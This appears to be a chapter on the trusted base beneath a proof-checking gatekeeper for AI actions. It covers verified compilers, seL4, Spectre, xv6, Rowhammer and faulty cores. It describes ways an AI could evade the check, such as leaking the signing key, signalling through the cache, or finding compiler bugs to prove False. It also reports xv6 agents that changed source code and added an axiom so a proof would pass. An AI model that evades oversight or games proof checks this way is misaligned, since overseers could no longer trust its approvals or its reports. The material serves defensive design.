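CompCert's theorem is about functions in Rocq, but the program people use comes out of the OCaml compiler, which nobody has verified. CakeML, the compiler behind Candle's machine code, has no such dependence because it compiled itself inside the proof assistant HOL4. Kumar, Myreen and colleagues, in *CakeML*, described this in 2014 as the first time anyone had bootstrapped a verified compiler, meaning that they had applied it to itself. In outline, the method is:

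1. The researchers write the compiler as a mathematical function, *compile*, and prove that for every program *p*, the code *compile*(*p*) behaves as *p* allows.
2. As with Candle, a tool turns *compile* into a provably equivalent CakeML program, called *source* here.
3. HOL4 works out *compile*(*source*) by applying the function's definition again and again, much as a student expands an algebraic expression. Every step is a logical inference, so the result is a theorem: *compile*(*source*) = *code*, where *code* is a long list of numbers.
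4. By step 1, *code* behaves as *source* allows. By step 2, *code* therefore does what *compile* does.

The 2014 version needed one more verified translation, from intermediate code to x86 instructions. No existing compiler is used to produce the result. HOL4 is itself a compiled program, but a bug in its compiler would matter only if it made HOL4 accept a false equation. The method is slow because every step is an inference, but it works for any CakeML program, including a proof checker.

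The guarantee allows one kind of failure, in which a compiled program runs out of memory and stops after producing only the beginning of its correct output. The output is guaranteed to be complete only if the program reports success. A gatekeeper should wait for that report, because otherwise it might act on "safe" when the full answer would have been "safe only if switch 12 stays closed".

The theorem about the machine code still assumed an accurate model of an Intel or ARM processor and an operating system that loads the program correctly. Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, replaced much of this assumption with proof. They designed a simple processor called Silver and proved that its circuit, described in the hardware language Verilog, carries out its instructions correctly. They also verified the code for input and output, so programs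 could run without an operating system. A single theorem connects a program's specification to the circuit. They ran several programs on Silver, including the CakeML compiler and a proof checker for higher-order logic. The proof checker is close to the core of a gatekeeper.

One of the old assumptions, about how a program's memory addresses line up, contradicted itself. No real machine could satisfy it, so CakeML's main theorem had, strictly speaking, guaranteed nothing about any real machine. HOL4 had correctly accepted the theorem, because anything follows from a contradiction. The repair was easy, but the researchers found the mistake only when they tried to prove that an actual processor satisfied the assumption.

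The first programs also failed to start on Silver because the start-up code and memory layout were slightly wrong. The theorem had not ruled this out, because a failed start-up check counted as running out of memory.

Silver is far too slow for most purposes. It takes about four hours to compile a one-line program, which a modern Intel processor can do in two or three seconds. The team ran Silver on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure, so people have to trust the chip, its memory and the commercial software that configures it. In the laboratory, an ARM processor running Linux loaded the memory and handled the output. This put Linux, a very large unverified program, back in the trusted base, though Lööw and colleagues suggest simpler ways to do both jobs.

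### lean-zip and the Lean runtime

Most verified programs depend on a runtime that nobody has verified. In early 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version in Lean of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented the result in a talk with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." One of the main theorems is that for any data smaller than 2³⁰ bytes, about a gigabyte, and any compression level,

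*decompress*(*compress*(*data*, *level*)) = *data*.

This covers every file that lean-zip has compressed, but not a file from an unknown source, which may not be the output of *compress*.

In April, Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent attack lean-zip, and reported the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up when it learned that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which feed a program altered inputs and watch for crashes, for about 19 hours. It also used tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 attack files based on known flaws in zlib. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is an excellent result because programs of this kind have a long history of such errors. It did find two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

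The first was in the code that reads ZIP archives. An archive's header gives the size of its contents, and lean-zip used this number without comparing it with the size of the file. The header of a 156-byte file could give a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory. Nobody had written a specification for this code, so there was nothing to verify it against.

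The second bug was in Lean's runtime and affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n*, using the extra 24 for its own records. The sum was a 64-bit number, which wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴. For the largest possible *n*,

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps round to 23.

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes but let the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. One of Lean's developers soon wrote a fix.

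The proofs could not have revealed this, because in Lean's logic an array of bytes is only a sequence. It has no position in memory and no 24-byte record, and there is always room for it. The proofs were correct, and neither repair changes them. The two bugs together show how one unverified part can expose another. The archive code passed an untrusted number to the runtime without checking it, and a simple check would have closed this route to both bugs.

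A gatekeeper has the same weakness, because its code has to read the AI's certificate before it can apply any rule of logic. If that code uses Lean's runtime, a bug that corrupts memory, such as the reference counter overflow fixed in August, could change the verdict.

### Compiled code inside a proof

lean-zip's theorems remained true when the runtime failed, because the proofs did not depend on running the program. Some Lean proofs do depend on running compiled code. Suppose a proof needs the fact that a very long calculation ends in "true". The proof kernel can repeat the calculation itself, but slowly. Lean also offers a short cut called native_decide, which compiles the calculation, runs it on the processor and, if the answer is "true", adds an axiom to that effect. The proof kernel accepts the axiom without checking it.

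The nonsense proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published in September used this shortcut. Some Lean functions have a mathematical definition for use in proofs and a separate, faster version for compiled programs. Nobody has to prove that the two agree, and they disagreed for the function that extracts part of a text. For one byte at an enormously distant position, the mathematical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. Ordinary reasoning therefore proved that the extracted part was empty, while native_decide proved that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". These results contradict each other, and a contradiction can be used to prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

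Lean's developers fixed the memory error behind the flaw within about three hours of the report, and the remaining disagreement within five days. The proof kernel had worked correctly, since the conclusion did follow from the axiom. Either listing the proof's axioms or running comparator would have revealed the extra axiom.

Rocq has had similar problems. Monniaux and Boulmé describe a programmer who declares that an external function always returns at least 3, then supplies one that returns 0. Rocq can prove that a test of this property returns "true", but the same test returns "false" when the program runs. CompCert's developers avoid such declarations. A bug in one of Rocq's fast evaluators for long calculations, involving types with more than 255 constructors, also once allowed a proof of False.

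With native_decide, a theorem depends on the proof kernel and also on Lean's compiler, its runtime and every fast version of a function that the calculation uses. The kernel is a compiled program too, so a gatekeeper cannot avoid compilers altogether. But the kernel is one fixed program, which its developers can test for years and build with several compilers. When a proof may run compiled code, whoever writes the proof chooses what to compile. An AI could search for a calculation that the compiler gets wrong, as Csmith did for less than $1,000 a bug, and a single success could give it a proof of False. A gatekeeper should therefore refuse certificates that rely on native_decide, even if the alternative is slower, or use a verified method of calculation such as Candle's.

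## Operating-system kernels: seL4 and the AI-verified xv6

Lööw and colleagues ran a proof checker on Silver without an operating system, but a practical gatekeeper will usually share its machine with other programs, such as device drivers and the software through which the AI submits its actions. The operating-system kernel has to keep these programs out of the checker's memory. It also has to give only the gatekeeper access to the devices that carry out actions, so that no action can bypass the check. If the gatekeeper signs its approvals with a secret key, the kernel has to keep that key from the AI.

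A kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, where a single bug can compromise the whole system. A microkernel reduces this risk by doing only the jobs that need privileged mode and leaving the rest, including most drivers and file systems, to ordinary programs. In 2009, the microkernel seL4 became the first general-purpose kernel with a proof that its C code matches its specification.

### The seL4 proofs

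*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and showed that they do only what the specification allows. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the project, reports 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof and about 25 person-years for the whole effort, including design and new tools. The group found 144 bugs while verifying the C code, after testing and student projects had found 16.

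Much of the work went into invariants. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) counts more than 150. One is that every reference the kernel might follow leads to an object of the expected kind. This is hard to maintain because the kernel can delete an object and reuse its memory, so it must first ensure that nothing still refers to the old object. The proof also implies that the kernel never crashes and that every call to it returns, whatever arguments a program passes. If the proof's assumptions hold, an AI cannot break into the kernel with a malformed request.

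The 2009 theorem covered seL4's C code, so people still had to trust the compiler. A verified compiler like CompCert relies on programs obeying the C standard, which kernel code deliberately breaks in places, so the seL4 team checks GCC's output instead. A tool translates each compiled function and its C original into the same simple notation, and automated provers try to show that the compiled function does only what the original allows. For functions that pass, a GCC bug matters only if the checking tools missed it. By 2014 this check worked for all the C functions covered by the original proof at GCC's first level of optimisation. At the second level, which produces faster code, it worked for 214 of 266 functions.

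Correct code isolates nothing if the specification lets one program overwrite another, so the team also proved security theorems about the specification. Programs in seL4 act on other objects through capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each permit certain operations on one object. Suppose the AI's program has a capability to send messages to the gatekeeper, and only the gatekeeper has one for the network card. A policy *p* records who may do what to whom. Two theorems then apply to any kernel call by the AI's program that takes the system from state *s* to state *s*′:

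- **Authority confinement.** If the capabilities in *s* stay within *p*, so do those in *s*′.
- **Integrity.** The call changes only what *p* allows the AI's program to change.

After the AI's first call, integrity guarantees that the checker's private memory is unchanged, and authority confinement guarantees that *p* still holds. The same argument covers every later call, whatever code the AI runs. The policy must not let the AI's program control another program or pass capabilities to one. The theorems also do not rule out the gatekeeper misusing its own capabilities, so its code needs a separate proof.

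These two theorems took only 7.4 person-months, because the team could prove them about the short specification and rely on the 2009 result to carry them over to the code.

Confidentiality is harder to state because reading a secret leaves no visible change. The researchers compare two runs that are identical except for the secret. If the AI's program can observe no difference between them, the secret has not leaked to it. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre that ran the project at the time, presented this theorem. It ignores timing and requires the system to switch off device interrupts and devices' direct access to memory.

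If the gatekeeper answers the AI, the policy must let information flow from the gatekeeper to the AI. The theorem then cannot show that the answers leave out the signing key. A designer could keep the key in a third program that communicates only with the gatekeeper, but would still have to prove that the gatekeeper does not pass the key on.

### What seL4 takes for granted

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the project's assumptions. The proofs do not cover the assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm processors, which handles entry to and exit from the kernel. They leave out about 1,200 lines of boot code and the management of the processor's caches, the small fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. The developers have reviewed these parts by hand. The proofs also assume that the processor behaves as the formal model predicts and that Isabelle checked this particular proof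 correctly.

The assumption about devices is the most awkward one for a gatekeeper. Many devices use direct memory access (DMA), which means they read and write memory without going through the processor. A misbehaving one could overwrite the kernel. seL4's developers say the proof holds on a system with such devices only if their drivers are verified. The graphics processors and other accelerators that run large AI models use DMA, so the gatekeeper would be safer on a separate machine from the AI. That machine's network card may use DMA too, but it is much simpler to control.

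Processors often have a unit that restricts which memory each device can reach. However, seL4's *Verified Configurations* warns that none of the verified versions takes this unit into account. The proofs also differ from one processor to another:

| Processor | C code matches specification | Machine code matches C | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
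| 32-bit Arm, running virtual machines | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | Yes | No | No | No |

Each row holds only for particular boards and settings. The entry for RISC-V machine code comes from Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. For 64-bit Arm, the configurations page still lists the integrity proof as in progress, but the announcement *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that the verification company Proofcraft has finished both security proofs. The x86 processors found in most servers have the weakest guarantees. The multicore versions of seL4 are unverified.

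By 2022 the proofs had grown to more than a million lines (Andronick 2022, *The seL4 Verification Journey*). The developers of seL4 report that nobody has found a mismatch between the verified code and its specification since 2009. They have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including boot code and code that depends on assumptions about the hardware or the compiler. Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in distributed systems.

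### Spectre, Meltdown and time protection

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that let a program read secret data it should not have been able to read. Spectre affected almost every fast processor then on sale, and Meltdown mainly affected Intel's.

Both exploit speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed. Suppose a program checks that a number *i* is below 100 before it reads entry *i* of a table. Fetching the data for the check may take a long time, so the processor predicts that the check will succeed and carries on. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, and the program's variables are the same as if it had never run those instructions.

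But the discarded work leaves a trace in the cache. If *i* was 5,000, the processor may have read a secret far beyond the end of the table and used it to choose which memory location to load next. That location is now in the cache, where a later read takes perhaps a few billionths of a second instead of a hundred. A program that can time its own reads can find the fast location and work out the secret from it. In Meltdown, the processor worked ahead with data from the kernel's memory before enforcing the rule that barred the program from reading it.

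Every theorem about seL4 remained true. The kernel still did only what its specification allowed, and integrity held because the attacks changed no data. Even the confidentiality theorem remained valid, because it covers only information that passes through the parts of the machine in its model. That model leaves out the caches and clock of a real processor, so secrets could leak from a system that met every condition in the proof.

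Such a leak would not change a gatekeeper's verdict, but it might expose the gatekeeper's signing key, which an AI could use to forge approvals. An AI could also use the cache for the kind of deliberate signalling that Lampson described. Its program could send a message to another program with network access, one bit at a time, by filling the cache or leaving it empty.

Manufacturers and operating-system developers responded with patches for particular leaks. Heiser's seL4 group proposed a more general defence called time protection. An operating system already divides memory among programs, and time protection extends this to everything that affects how fast a program runs. The kernel uses three methods:

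1. **Divide what programs share.** Each group of programs gets memory that maps to its own part of the large shared cache.
2. **Reset what it cannot divide.** The kernel clears the small caches and the records behind the processor's guesses before it switches to another group.
3. **Hide how long the reset took.** Clearing a full cache takes longer than clearing an empty one, so the delay could itself carry a message. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time has passed before it lets the next group run.

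This works only if the hardware lets the kernel divide or reset every piece of hidden state. An ordinary processor manual specifies the results of instructions but not their effects on that state, and many processors have no complete reset. The group has asked manufacturers for a stronger contract that includes a complete reset. Researchers added a reset instruction to an open-source RISC-V processor and closed the channels they had measured. The connection between processor cores and memory is harder to divide, so programs running at the same time on different cores may still be able to signal by slowing each other down. seL4's stated assumptions still exclude timing channels from the confidentiality proof.

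### Verifying xv6 as machine code

xv6 is a small version of Unix that MIT uses for teaching. In work first released in September 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified it with AI agents. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, which compile to 8,725 instructions. The proof takes up about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, of which tools generated about a fifth and agents wrote the rest.

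The xv6 project took 102 days, including the time to build its verification framework. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words, and spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, plus the cost of cloud computers. They still had to supply the main ideas. Agents were good at finishing proofs but bad at choosing abstractions, and several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal. seL4 took 25 person-years, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the seL4 team had to invent many of its methods and proved some things that the xv6 project did not.

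The theorem is about the bytes in xv6's compiled image. If a machine that fits the formal model starts with these bytes in memory and a given disk image, the kernel's invariants hold at every later step. If the compiler, assembler or linker had introduced an error that broke an invariant, the proof would have failed, so people do not have to trust these tools. The theorem also covers boot code and handwritten assembly, which seL4's proofs leave out.

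The drawback is that the proof has to account for every optimization the compiler makes. At one point xv6 divides a number by 360, which is 8 × 45, and GCC compiles this without a division instruction. The compiled code shifts the number right by three bits to divide it by 8, then multiplies the result by a constant *M* chosen so that 45 × *M* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2⁶⁴. The processor keeps only the last 64 bits of the product, which are the correct quotient when the shifted number is an exact multiple of 45.

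A smaller version of the trick works with 4-bit numbers, where the processor keeps only the remainder after division by 16. Because 5 × 13 = 65, which leaves a remainder of 1, multiplying a multiple of 5 by 13 gives the same result as dividing it by 5. For example, 15 × 13 = 195, which leaves a remainder of 3, the same as 15 ÷ 5. The xv6 proof shows that GCC's version is correct for the numbers that can occur.

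Any change to the source code moves instructions and breaks many proofs. People would be reluctant to repair them after every change, but agents did so 26 times, and each repair typically took about 35 minutes.

xv6 also runs on several processor cores at once. If two cores add 1 to the same counter, both may read 5 and both may write 6, so one addition is lost. xv6 prevents this with a lock that only one core can hold. The proof treats access to each piece of memory as something a core can own. Taking the lock gives the core ownership of the counter, and releasing the lock gives it up. Because no two cores can own the counter at once, researchers can prove one function at a time, and the logic guarantees that the result covers every order in which the cores might act.

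For a gatekeeper, the most useful part of the proof covers unknown programs, which may contain any instructions. It shows that after each step, the processor either is still in its restricted mode and has changed only the program's memory, or has jumped to the kernel's code. The researchers also discovered that a RISC-V program can put its core to sleep, which is harmless because the kernel's timer wakes it.

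Kaashoek and Zeldovich also proved what appears on the console when a user runs certain verified programs. If the user types "echo hello world", the only possible output is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. Once an unverified program has run in xv6's sandbox, the theorem does not cover the console until the machine restarts, because that program could print a fake prompt. The sandbox stops the program from changing files unless another program has already opened them for it.

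The xv6 theorem guarantees only that the kernel does nothing wrong. It does not guarantee that a program will ever finish or that one program's secrets cannot leak to another. seL4's confidentiality theorem partly covers such leaks. The xv6 theorem does cover a disk controller with direct memory access, provided the controller behaves as its model predicts.

### What the agents found, and what they tried

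The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in grep, a program that searches text. One kernel bug could have broken the isolation between programs. A processor core keeps copies of recent instructions in a cache, and some RISC-V processors do not update these copies when the memory changes. When xv6 loaded a new program into memory that an old one had used, a core could run the old program's instructions instead of the new one's. On a gatekeeper, the new program might be the checker and the old one something the AI had written. The fix was one instruction that updates the cache.

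The bug in grep made it stop without warning at any line of 1,023 or more bytes. A gatekeeper that used grep to look for forbidden commands would have missed everything after such a line.

Another bug, in the code that frees deleted files, made a theorem about creating files impossible to prove. An agent stuck on this theorem did not notice the bug. It once changed xv6's source code to make the proof go through, and another time it added a new axiom. The researchers caught the first change because the agent had no permission to change the official code, and the second because an automatic report lists every axiom the main theorem depends on.

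The researchers nearly missed a third problem. A theorem about recovery from crashes assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk, which made it worthless. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but the researchers had not fully read it and discovered the problem only when they asked whether the project was finished. Rocq had correctly accepted the proof. As with Moon and Varshney's document agent, a person had to notice that the theorem did not mean what it was supposed to.

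### The processor model

The trusted base of xv6 no longer includes the compiler, but it still includes Rocq's proof kernel, the command that lists the axioms, a Python script that turns the compiled image into data for Rocq, and the formal model of the machine, which is by far the largest item.

A formal processor model is a precise, machine-readable description of what every instruction does. seL4's machine-code proof uses an Arm model written at Cambridge. For xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official RISC-V model, written in Sail, and added their own models of shared memory, devices and power failures. In Rocq, the Sail model is about 21,000 lines and the additions are about 3,000. People have to trust these definitions, which together are longer than xv6 itself. This is still worthwhile because engineers can test the Sail model against real processors and reuse it for every RISC-V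 program.

The Sail model had a bug. The kernel gives each program a page table, which lists the memory the program may use, and the processor marks an entry when the program uses that memory. In the model, one core could read an entry, another could erase it, and the first could then write the whole entry back with its mark. The program would regain access to memory that the kernel had taken away and might since have given to the checker. The researchers found the bug when they could not prove that the page tables stayed correct. The model's developers agreed it was a mistake, and in the repaired model the processor reads and writes the entry in one indivisible step.

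This was the safer kind of mistake, because the model allowed something that a correct processor should not do. Such an error makes a true theorem harder to prove, so somebody is likely to notice it. If a model instead omits something that real processors do, the proof gets easier and nothing looks wrong. Spectre and Meltdown exposed such an omission in seL4's model.

Only a comparison with actual machines can reveal such omissions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 short test programs that they had written on a software emulator, a RISC-V board and a simulation of another processor. They then tried to prove that the model could also produce each result, and found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but the disk model carried out requests strictly in order, while the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. In the memory model, every core saw changes in the same order, which the tests disproved.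 They corrected both models and repaired the proofs.

The Sail model describes only one design for the cache of recent page-table entries, and the emulator sometimes kept an entry that the model would have dropped. The revised memory model is also stricter than the RISC-V standard, so the theorem does not cover every processor that meets the standard. The proof also depends on a correct translation from Sail into Rocq. When agents later moved the whole proof to Lean, they found that the Sail-to-Lean translator mistranslated "and" and "or" in some cases. The models of both kernels also assume that a bit in memory keeps its value until something writes to it.

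## Bit flips in verified systems: the 2003 Java attack and Rowhammer

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge, and heat, a cosmic ray or activity in a neighbouring cell can change the charge enough to turn a 1 into a 0. Such errors are rare, and most do nothing worse than crash a program. But in 2003, two Princeton researchers wrote a program that could turn most errors in its memory into a security breach, on a system whose safety rested on a mathematical proof.

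### How a flipped bit defeated Java's type checking

A Java virtual machine checks a program before running it, much as a gatekeeper checks a certificate. The check ensures that the program uses all data according to its type, so that it can't, for example, treat a number as a memory address and reach the virtual machine's private data. Researchers had proved that Java's type rules are sufficient to prevent this, and had checked some of the proofs by machine. But Govindavajhala and Appel (2003) pointed out in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* that all these proofs assume a computer that executes instructions faithfully. If a bit flips after the check, the program can read back a different value from the one it wrote, and the proofs no longer apply.

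The 2003 attack makes a program treat one object as two incompatible types. Suppose objects of type A have a whole number in their sixth slot, and objects of type B have a memory address there. The program can write any number into the slot by treating the object as type A, then use that number as an address by treating the object as type B. This lets it change anything in the virtual machine's memory, including the settings that control which files it may open.

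Nobody can predict which bit will flip, so the program has to make almost any flip useful. It fills memory with one A object and hundreds of thousands of B objects, and stores the address of the A object in almost every slot. It then reads the slots repeatedly until one changes. Flipping one bit of an address adds or subtracts a power of two. If every object takes up 1,024 bytes and the A object is at address 5,120, flipping the bit worth 2,048 gives 7,168, where another object begins. That object is almost certainly a B, but the program still treats it as an A. When the program looks in the slot where an A would keep a reference to a B, it finds the address of the one A object, so it now has references to that object under both types.

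On IBM's virtual machine, 26 of the 32 bits in each address were useful in this way. The program created 422,066 objects with 249 addresses in each, in a space of 467 megabytes. The share of all the bits in that space that would let it take over was therefore

(422,066 × 249 × 26) ÷ (467 × 2²⁰ × 8) ≈ 0.70.

Govindavajhala and Appel cite an earlier study of ssh, a program for logging in to remote computers, in which a random error in the program's code had about a 0.1% chance of compromising security. The comparison is rough, but it shows how much an attacker gains by choosing what is in memory when the error happens.

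The researchers also flipped random bits anywhere in the computer's memory, including parts their program did not occupy. On IBM's virtual machine, they took control in 998 of 3,032 trials, or 33%. Another 13% or so of the flips could crash the system, so the chance of taking control before a crash was about 71%. A more cautious version of the program, which ignored the riskier flips, would raise this to about 94%.

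Finally, the researchers produced real errors by opening a computer and placing a 50-watt desk lamp bulb about two centimetres from the memory chips. The chips began to make isolated errors somewhere between 80 and 100 °C, and a successful attack took about a minute of heating. In about 15 trials on IBM's machine, the success rate was close to the predicted 71%. A remote attacker would have to wait for a natural error, which the researchers expected to take several months on one desktop computer. With 10,000 such computers and one error per computer every three months, there would be about 110 errors a day.

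Govindavajhala and Appel write that their technique also applies to proof-carrying code, from which the proof-checking gatekeeper descends. A host that checks a stranger's program and then runs it alongside its own data has the same weakness as the Java virtual machine. Candle has this weakness too, because the theorem that no user's program can forge a result assumes that memory keeps its contents.

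### Rowhammer

Rowhammer lets a program cause the errors itself. DRAM, the usual kind of main memory, stores bits as charge in rows of cells. The charge slowly leaks away, so a circuit called the memory controller has every row refreshed regularly, about every 64 milliseconds in chips of the early 2010s. To read from a row, the chip opens the whole row by changing the voltage on a wire that runs along it. Each change slightly disturbs the cells in neighbouring rows and makes their charge leak faster. If a program opens a row often enough before its neighbours are next refreshed, some of their cells lose so much charge that their bits flip.

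*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) reports that opening a row 139,000 times could be enough to flip a bit. A chip can open a row about every 50 billionths of a second, or roughly 1.3 million times in 64 milliseconds, so an ordinary program could easily reach that number. The researchers caused errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A later summary, *RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016), adds that every module they tested from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable.

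An operating-system kernel isolates programs by controlling which addresses each one may use. Rowhammer bypasses this control because the attacking program reads only its own memory, which is allowed, but those reads flip bits in rows that don't belong to it. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) built the first two attacks that exploited this. One flipped bits in the page tables to gain full control of a Linux machine. The other escaped from Google's Native Client sandbox, which inspects a program's instructions before running them, by changing the instructions after the inspection.

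A similar bit flip in a page table under seL4 could let the AI's program write to the checker's memory. The integrity theorem would still be true of seL4's model of the machine, in which memory bits never flip this way.

### The defences and the attacks on them

Govindavajhala and Appel had recommended error-correcting memory, known as ECC, which stores extra bits with the data. A typical design adds 8 bits to every 64. A cruder code shows how it works and where it fails. Suppose the memory stores each bit four times, so that only 0000 and 1111 are valid:

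- After one flip, 0000 might become 0001. This is closer to 0000 than to 1111, so the memory restores the right value.
- After two flips, 0011 is equally close to both, so the memory can only report an error.
- After three flips, 0111 looks like 1111 with one error, and the memory "corrects" it to the wrong value without any warning.

Real codes use far fewer extra bits but have similar limits. Three random errors in one word are extremely unlikely, but an attacker can try to cause them. *Rowhammer* (Cojocar and Leong, 2026), a review by two Intel employees, lists successful attacks on ECC in DDR3 and DDR4, the memory standards that preceded today's DDR5.

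Chip makers then added a defence called target row refresh, which looks for rows that a program opens unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. It has only a few counters, which an attacker can occupy by opening many decoy rows. The TRRespass attack did this on DDR4 memory. A later attack, Blacksmith, opened the decoys less often than the rows that did the damage, and caused up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte.

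DDR5 was harder to attack. When researchers reported the first bit flips on it in 2024, AMD recommended ECC and more frequent refreshing, among other measures. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) then worked out how the newer chips choose which rows to refresh. The chips left few gaps, and an attack had to stay in step with thousands of refreshes to use them. *Phoenix* stays in step by detecting when it has missed a refresh and adjusting. It caused flips on all 15 devices tested, and took full control of a desktop computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds.

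Antipov (2026) notes in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* that SK Hynix made all 15 devices. Antipov also reports that new start-up software for some AMD desktop computers now uses a more protective refresh mode by default. The hardware site PC Games Hardware, which described the change, gives no measurements of its own of the slowdown. Some computers with manually tuned memory may become unstable. Antipov adds that there are no confirmed Rowhammer attacks outside research.

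A more reliable defence would count the openings of every row, which would make decoys useless. The memory industry has approved a standard for this, called per-row activation counting. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* explains that DDR5 systems now in use do not support it. Marazzi and colleagues consider such counters, or something equally principled, mandatory for secure devices. Cojocar and Leong are less hopeful about any single remedy and consider Rowhammer "unlikely to be solved completely".

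### Graphics memory and GPUThor

The AI a gatekeeper guards against will probably run on graphics processors, which have their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first Rowhammer flips in that memory, on an Nvidia RTX A6000. They reduced a neural network's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by changing one bit. Nvidia advised its customers to switch on ECC.

In April 2026 researchers announced two attacks in which a program on the graphics card gained control of the main computer's memory, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Both worked only if the unit that restricts which memory each device can reach was off, which is the default on many computers. A third attack, released within days, worked with the unit on. These attacks are another reason to keep the gatekeeper on a separate machine from the AI.

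ECC still stopped all these attacks. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, defeated it by hammering the rows much harder. They found that the graphics card merges repeated requests for the same data, which had weakened earlier attacks, and that its built-in defence acts much less often than people had thought. On an A6000 with ECC switched off, *GPUHammer* caused 16 flips per gigabyte and *GPUThor* about 114,000. An attack that would have taken 21.9 hours with the older method now takes 1.1 minutes, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

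With so many flips, some fall close together. On four graphics card models, Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips, which ECC can detect but not correct, and two triple flips, which it can miss. They then enabled ECC on the A6000 and still took control of the computer.

The attack defeated ECC in two ways. In one, ECC changed a triple bit flip to a wrong value and the card kept running. In the other, ECC detected a double flip, but the card took about 10 milliseconds to stop, and in that time the attacking program used the corrupted data. A gatekeeper therefore needs a machine that detects the error and stops before acting on the result.

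The Next Web reports that the researchers found no bit flips in two other kinds of graphics memory, HBM and GDDR7. They see no complete fix for the affected cards without new hardware.

### What an attacker must control

A Rowhammer attacker has to open chosen rows of memory very fast. Repeated reads normally come from the processor's caches and never reach the memory chip, so the attacker has to bypass the caches. The attacker also has to work out which addresses share a bank of memory and which rows are close together, evade the chip's defences, and get something valuable stored next to the rows under attack. In most demonstrations, the attacker does all this by running a program on the target machine that needs no special privileges. *Thunderhammer* (2025) lists attacks from inside virtual machines and web browsers.

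An AI agent that can run code on the gatekeeper's machine would be in that position. If the AI can only submit certificates, the danger is conjectural. The checker's own code determines which memory it reads, and checking a certificate doesn't require bypassing the caches or timing reads to the refreshes. The AI would also have to guess in advance which bit would flip, because a certificate is complete before the check begins, whereas the Java program could wait for an error, find it and then use it.

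In some other settings, however, attackers have caused bit flips by sending only data. *Thunderhammer* reports flips caused by a device plugged into an expansion slot or a Thunderbolt port, and it mentions earlier attacks through network cards, where the sender does not need to run a program on the target. The targets were not proof checkers, but these attacks make it unsafe to assume that data can never determine how a machine uses its memory.

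The kind of checker probably matters a great deal. A simple checker reads through a certificate roughly once. Lean's proof kernel also performs calculations, and the certificate determines which ones, on what data and for how long. An AI might submit a false claim about a very long calculation, so that an error at any of many points could make the claim appear true. This would give the AI part of the advantage that the Java program gained by filling memory. It is an open question whether a certificate could also cause the error.

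Designers can make these attacks harder. A checker whose working data fits in the processor's cache rarely opens a row of main memory, and one of Keel's example certificates is only 852 bytes long. Keel's work budget also limits how many operations a certificate can cause. Rowhammer does not affect the kind of memory used in caches, but Govindavajhala and Appel warn that this memory has more natural errors than DRAM and needs its own error correction.

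### Processors that miscalculate

Processors can also give wrong answers when nobody is attacking them. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes "mercurial cores", processor cores at Google that had passed the manufacturer's tests but occasionally miscalculated. Such a core may work correctly almost all the time and fail only on certain instructions with certain data. It doesn't crash or report an error, so the wrong result spreads to whatever uses it next.

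One core made mistakes when encrypting data and matching mistakes when decrypting it. A test that encrypted and decrypted a file on that core would have returned the original, but decrypting the same encrypted file on any other core produced nonsense.

Hochschild and colleagues estimated a few such cores per several thousand machines. Newer figures are no better. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report that defective chips of every type in Google's data centres escape factory tests at least ten times as often as industry targets allow. According to a personal blog post, TianPan.co's *When the Hardware Lies* (2026), Meta found about one fault per thousand devices in a study of more than a million processors. At that rate, an operator with 5,000 gatekeepers should expect about five to be faulty.

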